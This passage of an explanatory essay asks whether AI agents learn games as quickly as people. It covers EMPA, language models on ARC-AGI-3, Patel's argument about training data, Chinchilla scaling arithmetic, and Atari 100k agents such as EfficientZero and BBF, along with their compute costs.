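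Those methods depend on the built-in knowledge, however. An agent can't plan to touch an unfamiliar object unless it already divides the screen into objects. It is therefore hard to tell how much of EMPA's speed comes from its knowledge and how much from its algorithm, but EMPA does show that learning simple games at human speed doesn't require an undiscovered learning rule. The test also favoured EMPA, because the games were written in the same description language that it uses for its hypotheses, so the true rules were nearly always among its possible hypotheses. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work without such a close match, and where people's assumptions come from.

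### Pretrained models on unfamiliar games

Researchers can use large language models to test the effect of learned knowledge instead of built-in knowledge. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and often images, then give them a game they haven't seen. If deep learning can acquire the relevant knowledge by itself, such a model should need little practice.

Early in 2026, leading AI models seemed much worse than people at video games. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested seven of them on 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, and the best scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues wrote in a 2026 paper that a language model faces "almost certain failure" on a game it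 hasn't seen. They proposed a harder test, in which one system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store in about the time a person needs.

Since then, models have caught up with people on *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark of unfamiliar games that counts actions. Its games are puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 486 members of the public took part in the human study, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes per game. A model loses points for every action beyond the human baseline. *Schema* (2026) describes the penalty as quadratic, so it is much larger for a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline than for one that takes 1.5 times as many.

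OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, partly because the official test discarded the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing long histories tripled the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By mid-November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

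So pretrained networks need no more experience than people do on these games. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. EMPA does something similar, but nobody had to write a language of game rules into Astra. These results are probably the best evidence that ordinary deep learning can produce a fast learner once it has the right background knowledge.

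The result has limits as a comparison with Atari. The puzzles are turn-based and deterministic, so a model can take unlimited time before each move, whereas a Frostbite player has to jump before the floe drifts away. Developers can also study the 25 public games, although the reported scores come from a separate set. The benchmark doesn't count computation, and Astra's best run cost about $19,000 over 55 games, or some $340 a game. Togelius's larger challenge, which involves long commercial games played in real time, is also a different test from the one these models passed.

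### Where the knowledge comes from

AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that background knowledge explains the gap in sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. If a model needs that much text to acquire its background knowledge, it is still learning inefficiently, but during pretraining instead of during the game.

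A common answer is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for people. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning and good internal rewards, and that people learn the detailed knowledge during their lives.

His argument is good evidence against people inheriting anything like a trained language model, but it is much weaker against their inheriting the kind of assumptions that help in Atari. EMPA allows for just 14 kinds of interaction between objects, and a list of those takes up almost no space. Even DQN's entire trained network would fit in about seven megabytes. The genome could hold such knowledge several hundred times over, though that doesn't show that genes can wire it into a brain.

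Another answer is that people take in a huge amount of data through their senses. Patel and Byrnes both reply by pointing to blind people, and Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Both cases are evidence against explaining people's advantage by the quantity of data, but not against explaining it by prior knowledge, since a blind child also learns by touch that objects are solid and stay where they are put.

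Patel's other objection is that models remain slow learners even after pretraining. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 scores because they concern a different kind of learning. A model playing a puzzle keeps what it has discovered in its notes and recent reasoning without changing its weights, whereas the expert examples are used to change the weights. Knowledge from pretraining evidently makes learning within a puzzle fast, but it may help less with skills that take a person months to build.

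### The size of the brain

The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons whose strengths change as a person learns. If each synapse counts as one weight, which is a crude assumption, the brain is about 60 million times the size of DQN's network. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance. AI companies have had plenty of data but limited computing power, so they have trained relatively small networks on a lot of data. In human evolution, data was the tighter limit, because a lifetime supplies only so much experience, whereas larger brains could evolve if there was enough food to support them.

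If this is why people learn quickly, a machine that learned the same way would need a much larger network, and would probably also use more computation on each experience by replaying it and imagining alternatives. People who make this argument conclude that closing the gap will take more compute than today's systems use, whereas Byrnes expects it to take less.

Patel's reply uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022, in the work that produced a model called Chinchilla:

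L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Adding weights shrinks only the middle term, so the error from limited data remains however large the network is.

To see how much data size can save, start with a model that makes the best use of its compute. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so 1% more weights means about 1% less text. At the best balance, such a swap leaves the error unchanged, which requires

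α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to that whole amount before the model does any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that gives this error, then

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the Chinchilla exponents of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. If both exponents were 0.3, the factor would be 10. Patel gives a figure of roughly 10 and compares it with a human advantage that he estimates at thousands to millions. Even an infinitely large model of the current kind would close only a small part of that gap.

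The same formula supports the claim that gaining sample efficiency through size takes much more compute. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion weights, so they would have to be 20 times larger to match the brain's 100 trillion synapses. That increase would cut the text needed by a factor of about 4.5 but raise total training compute more than fourfold.

The limit of 8.5 is weak evidence about Atari. It applies only to a network that already has the best size for its compute, and nobody has shown that DQN's network had that size. If the size term were ten times the data term, an infinite network would cut the data needed by a factor of about 5,000. The limit also depends heavily on the exponents, despite Patel's remark that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. If both exponents were 0.1, the limit would be about 1,000.

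The formula also describes a model trained on a fixed body of text, while an Atari agent produces its own data and reaches more of a game only as it improves. Experiments on the games themselves are therefore needed to show how much a larger network helps an agent with two hours of play.

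## What agents achieve with two hours of play

The most direct way to compare learning algorithms with people is to give an agent about as much play as the human tester had and compare their scores. Since 2019 researchers have done this with a benchmark called Atari 100k. An agent starts from random weights and gets 100,000 steps on each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes, per game. Researchers then summarize its human-normalized scores with one or more of three averages: the mean, the median and the interquartile mean (IQM). These often differ, so an agent can be "human-level" on one and not on another.

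The benchmark began with SimPLe, an agent that learned to predict the next screen from the player's actions and then practised inside its own predictions. Its median score was 14.4% and its mean was 44.3%. Kacper Kielak soon retuned Rainbow to learn more from each step. The retuned agent's median of 20.4% was higher than SimPLe's, but its mean of 26.4% was lower.

### EfficientZero

In 2021, EfficientZero became the first agent to beat the human tester on both mean and median score. Ye, Liu and colleagues report a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0% in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Other papers use a later set of scores for the same agent, about 194% and 109%. EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which scored 56.2% and 22.7% with the same two hours of play, and three changes account for the difference.

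The most important one concerns the model. MuZero converts the screen into an internal state, a long list of numbers, and predicts how each action will change that state. It never compares the predicted state with what the next screen looked like. It learns only from whether the rewards, values and moves it derives from the state turn out right, and in two hours of play these provide little to learn from. EfficientZero also converts the real next screen into a state, and training pulls the prediction towards it:

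predicted state after action a → state computed from the real next screen

Each step now supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of a handful. Ye and colleagues call this a self-supervised consistency loss. To see its effect, they trained a second network to turn predicted states back into pictures, which were recognizable with the consistency loss but not without it. EfficientZero's predicted states therefore contain information about what is on the screen, which brings its model a little closer to the model of the game itself that Lake and colleagues had in mind.

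The second change deals with the timing of rewards. If a Pong player stands still while the ball flies past, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point but hard to predict on which frame. MuZero predicts the reward at each step, and its errors add up as it predicts further ahead. EfficientZero instead predicts the value prefix, which is the total reward over the next several steps.

The third change corrects old targets. An agent with little data has to reuse play from early in training, when it played badly, so the rewards it earned then are a poor guide to what it would earn now. EfficientZero takes only the first few rewards from an old game, and takes fewer the older the game is. It estimates the rest with a new search using its current network.

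Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without corrected targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |

All three improvements are to the learning algorithm, and none gives the agent knowledge of a particular game. Together they more than tripled MuZero's mean score.

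### BBF and the size of the network

Two years later, BBF, a model-free agent descended from DQN, did about as well without planning ahead. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports an IQM of 104.5% for BBF and 102.0% for EfficientZero. The difference is too small to mean much, since the EfficientZero figure comes from three training runs per game and the BBF figure from 50.

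BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width, and about 39 million weights, compared with DQN's 1.7 million. BBF makes eight learning updates per step of play (a replay ratio of 8), whereas DQN makes one every four steps. Training this often on so little data makes a network fit its early experience too closely. To prevent that, every 40,000 updates BBF randomizes the weights in its last layers and moves those in its earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps the stored play after each reset, so the network can relearn from it.

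BBF also shortens its learning targets after each reset. At first, each target adds up ten steps of real rewards before relying on the network's own estimate, and over the next 10,000 updates the number of steps falls to three. Longer targets spread information faster but lead to less accurate values, so BBF uses them first.

Like EfficientZero, BBF learns to predict its own future internal states, and it performed much worse when this was removed. The two best approaches of the time therefore shared a main component, although EfficientZero is called model-based and BBF model-free.

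These experiments also bear on whether brain size explains people's advantage. Widening BBF's network improved its performance up to four times the standard width, with no clear further gain at eight. SR-SPR, the agent BBF was built from, performed best at one or two times the standard width and far worse beyond that. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reports that widening BBF's network to about 210 million weights, at a replay ratio of 2, reduced its IQM from 84% to 72%. Splitting a similar number of weights among five networks and averaging their estimates raised it to 96%. A larger network can therefore improve sample efficiency, but only with a suitable training method. These networks have hundreds of thousands of times fewer weights than the brain has synapses, so the results are weak evidence of what happens at that scale.

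### Later agents

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest mean and median scores of the agents discussed here, 242.8% and 128.6%, although the paper's individual game scores give about 268% and 123%. Its agent searches more efficiently than EfficientZero and uses only imagined continuations to estimate values for old play.

The newer model-based agents mostly avoid searching before each move. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the part of the agent that chooses actions entirely on imagined play. It also rewards that part for imagining situations where four copies of the agent's predictor disagree, which leads it to explore situations the predictor hasn't yet learned to predict well. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to Simulus the task of predicting which parts of the screen are about to change. The paper describes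 the resulting agent, EASimulus, as the first model-based agent with a superhuman IQM, but its comparison leaves out agents that search, such as EfficientZero, which had already reached 102%.

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above the tester | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% | not given | 2 of 26 | 4% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 190% | 116% | 102% | 14 | 6% |
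| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 104.5% | 12 | 54% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | not given | 15 | 25% |
| Simulus (2025) | 165% | 98% | 99% | 13 | 5% |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | 182% | 77% | 100.4% | 12 | 12% |
| MeanQ-BBF | not given | not given | 96% | 10 | 44% |

MeanQ-BBF, the group of five networks described above, ran at a replay ratio of 2 to save computing time. Its 96% is therefore an improvement on BBF at that setting, not a record.

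Small differences in this table are unreliable. When Peng and colleagues reran Simulus, they got a median of 73.7% instead of 98.2% and an IQM of 91.3% instead of 99.0%. The best agents' IQM has stayed close to the tester's level since 2021.

### What the averages hide

Frostbite shows how far an agent with a good average can fall short on a single game. In the table that Schwarzer and colleagues published, random play scores 65.2, the tester 4,334.7 and BBF 2,384.8, so BBF's normalized score is

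(2,384.8 − 65.2) ÷ (4,334.7 − 65.2) = 2,319.6 ÷ 4,269.5 = 54%

EfficientZero scored 296.3 points on Frostbite, a human-normalized score of 5%. Participants in the study by Tsividis and colleagues averaged more than that, 356 points, in their first game. BBF's score also calls for some caution because its results vary widely between runs. *Ensemble* reports five runs of BBF on Frostbite, with an average of 2,419 points and a standard deviation of about 1,470.

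The mean hides such failures because scores have no upper limit, so a very high score on one game can offset low scores on others. BBF scores 1,281% on Breakout, which is more than a fifth of its total over 26 games. Breakout makes up an even larger share of EfficientZero's total, and without it EfficientZero's mean would drop from 190% to about 142%. The median does not reflect how badly an agent does on its worst games, and the IQM excludes the lowest quarter of runs, which often come from those same few games.

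A fourth measure, the optimality gap, averages how far runs fall short of the tester's score. A run that reaches 30% of that score counts as 0.7, and any run at or above 100% counts as zero. The average is 0.344 for BBF and 0.371 for EfficientZero, so both remain well short of human level across the whole set.

*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) divides the 26 games into 13 on which four earlier agents had done well and 13 on which they had done badly. DIAMOND, an agent with a mean of 146%, scored 21 times higher on the first group than on the second. The difficult games tend to have more possible actions and more shooting, where the outcome depends on timing. Sorting the games by agents' scores made some gap inevitable, but that alone would hardly produce a factor of 21 for a different agent. BBF averages about 357% on the first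 group and 92% on the second, a ratio of only about four, though Demon Attack alone accounts for more than half of the second average.

The choice of 26 games also helps the agents. It leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing, two of the games that took Agent57 the longest, and the *Ensemble* paper describes the set as needing no advanced exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games and found them considerably harder for it. But DQN also did worse on those games, and BBF's design choices helped at least as much there, so BBF doesn't seem to have been tuned specifically to the benchmark's games. Other agents have had help with individual games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, random moves almost never reach the far side. Cohen and colleagues made Simulus choose its actions much less randomly in that one game, and it scored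 31.9, while EfficientZero V2 scored zero.

A high score also doesn't mean that an agent has understood the game, as Blüml and colleagues found when they tested agents on games altered with a toolkit called HackAtari. Like the agents in that study, BBF and EfficientZero practise on a single fixed version of each game, so there is little reason to expect them to cope better with such changes.

### Weak baselines

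Some of the reported progress between SimPLe and EfficientZero may come from poor comparisons. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers assumed the best agents at 200 million frames would also be the best at 400,000, and so compared new agents with the wrong older ones. Korkmaz trained a plain dueling network, a 2016 design, on the two-hour budget. It beat several more elaborate agents that researchers had used as baselines. It also beat one version of DrQ, which learns from randomly altered copies of each screen, by 15% and came within 11% of another. DrQ's original paper had reported an 82% gain.

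Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason why rankings can reverse. In a simplified setting where values are weighted sums of d features, the reward an agent loses over K games, compared with perfect play, grows roughly as

d × √K + √d × I × K

where I is the error that remains even with the best possible weights. A more flexible agent has a larger d and a smaller I. The first term dominates when K is small, so the simpler agent wins. The second takes over as K grows, and the flexible agent pulls ahead. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but the experiments show similar reversals.

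This criticism weakens claims that one agent improved on another by some percentage. It weakens the comparison with people much less, because an agent's score relative to the tester doesn't depend on which other agents the researchers ran.

### The price in computation

Agents that learn from only two hours of play compensate by doing more computation per hour of play. The figures below come from Schwarzer and colleagues, except those for Simulus and DQN. They are only a rough guide because the agents ran on different chips.

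| Agent | Training for one game | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per hour of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | a week on one 2015 chip | 168 | 0.2 |
| EfficientZero | 8.5 hours on four chips, plus 512 processor cores | 34 | 18 |
| IRIS, a model-based agent | a week on half an A100 | 84 | 45 |
| SR-SPR | 24 hours on a quarter of an A100 | 6 | 3 |
| BBF | 10 hours on half an A100 | 5 | 3 |
| Simulus | 12 hours on an RTX 4090 | 12 | 6 |

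BBF uses about 15 times as many GPU-hours per hour of play as DQN did, on a far faster chip. Raising the replay ratio further or adding networks improves performance but takes more compute. MeanQ-BBF, which adds networks, took about eight times as much compute to train as BBF at the same replay ratio.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the brain. An A100 can carry out at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, so five GPU-hours is at most 5.6 × 10^18 operations. Spread over 111 minutes of play, that is

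5.6 × 10^18 ÷ 6,667 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^14 operations per second of play

Programs rarely use a chip fully, so the true figure is probably several times lower. It still falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 for the brain, whereas OpenAI Five used about 5 × 10^10 per second of Dota. The agents that come closest to human sample efficiency on Atari also come much closer than OpenAI Five to the brain's estimated rate of computation.

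### Whether replayed play counts as experience

It is debatable whether an agent has learned from two hours of play if it trains on each moment hundreds of times. The example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is an argument for counting the extra practice. Ye and colleagues put its training at 21 million games, which would take a professional playing five games a day about 11,500 years. AlphaZero knew the rules and played all those games against itself inside a computer. If only contact with the outside world counted as experience, AlphaZero would have needed none and would be the most sample-efficient learner ever built. Hardly anyone would describe it that way, so it seems inconsistent to ignore the practice that EfficientZero gets inside its own model.

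Researchers who count only real interaction do so because it wears out robots and can harm patients, while imagined mistakes use only computing time. People also go over past events and imagine future ones, and the human tester's two hours don't include that time either.

AlphaZero's simulator follows the true rules, so it can learn something new about their consequences from each game. But EfficientZero has to learn its model from 400,000 real frames, and it can't learn about unseen parts of the game from imagined play. Real play is therefore the right measure of how much information about a game a learner needs. Imagined and replayed play belongs in the count of computation, which already includes it.

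Counting replay as experience wouldn't erase the progress since DQN in any case. BBF makes 800,000 updates on 32 remembered steps each, or 25.6 million steps in total, which would take about 474 hours to play. DQN's 12.5 million updates of the same size come to 400 million steps, or about 7,400 hours. By this count BBF still learned from about a sixteenth as much as DQN, and it roughly matched DQN's scores. (By real play alone, Schwarzer and colleagues put the advantage at 500-fold in one comparison and at 256 hours against two in another.)

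### Twenty minutes of play

Two hours is a long time by human standards, since newcomers make most of their early progress within minutes. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers forecast a harder milestone, "Atari fifty", in which a program beats human novices on half of the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. Twenty minutes is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 steps, less than a fifth of the steps allowed in Atari 100k.

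The closest evidence is a learning curve for BBF at the lower replay ratio of 2, which takes less compute. After 50,000 steps, or 56 minutes, its IQM was already higher than several recent agents had reached after 100,000. But an IQM doesn't show on how many games an agent is ahead, and it compares the agent with the tester, who was far better than a novice.

With the full two hours, BBF would probably meet Atari fifty. The Frostbite recruits had reached about 22% of the tester's level after five minutes, and BBF finishes above 22% on 22 of the 26 games. Novices would have improved by the twentieth minute, though, and they may do better on other games. An existing agent might already meet Atari fifty, but this is unconfirmed because none of the papers on these agents compares scores at 18,000 steps with those of novices.
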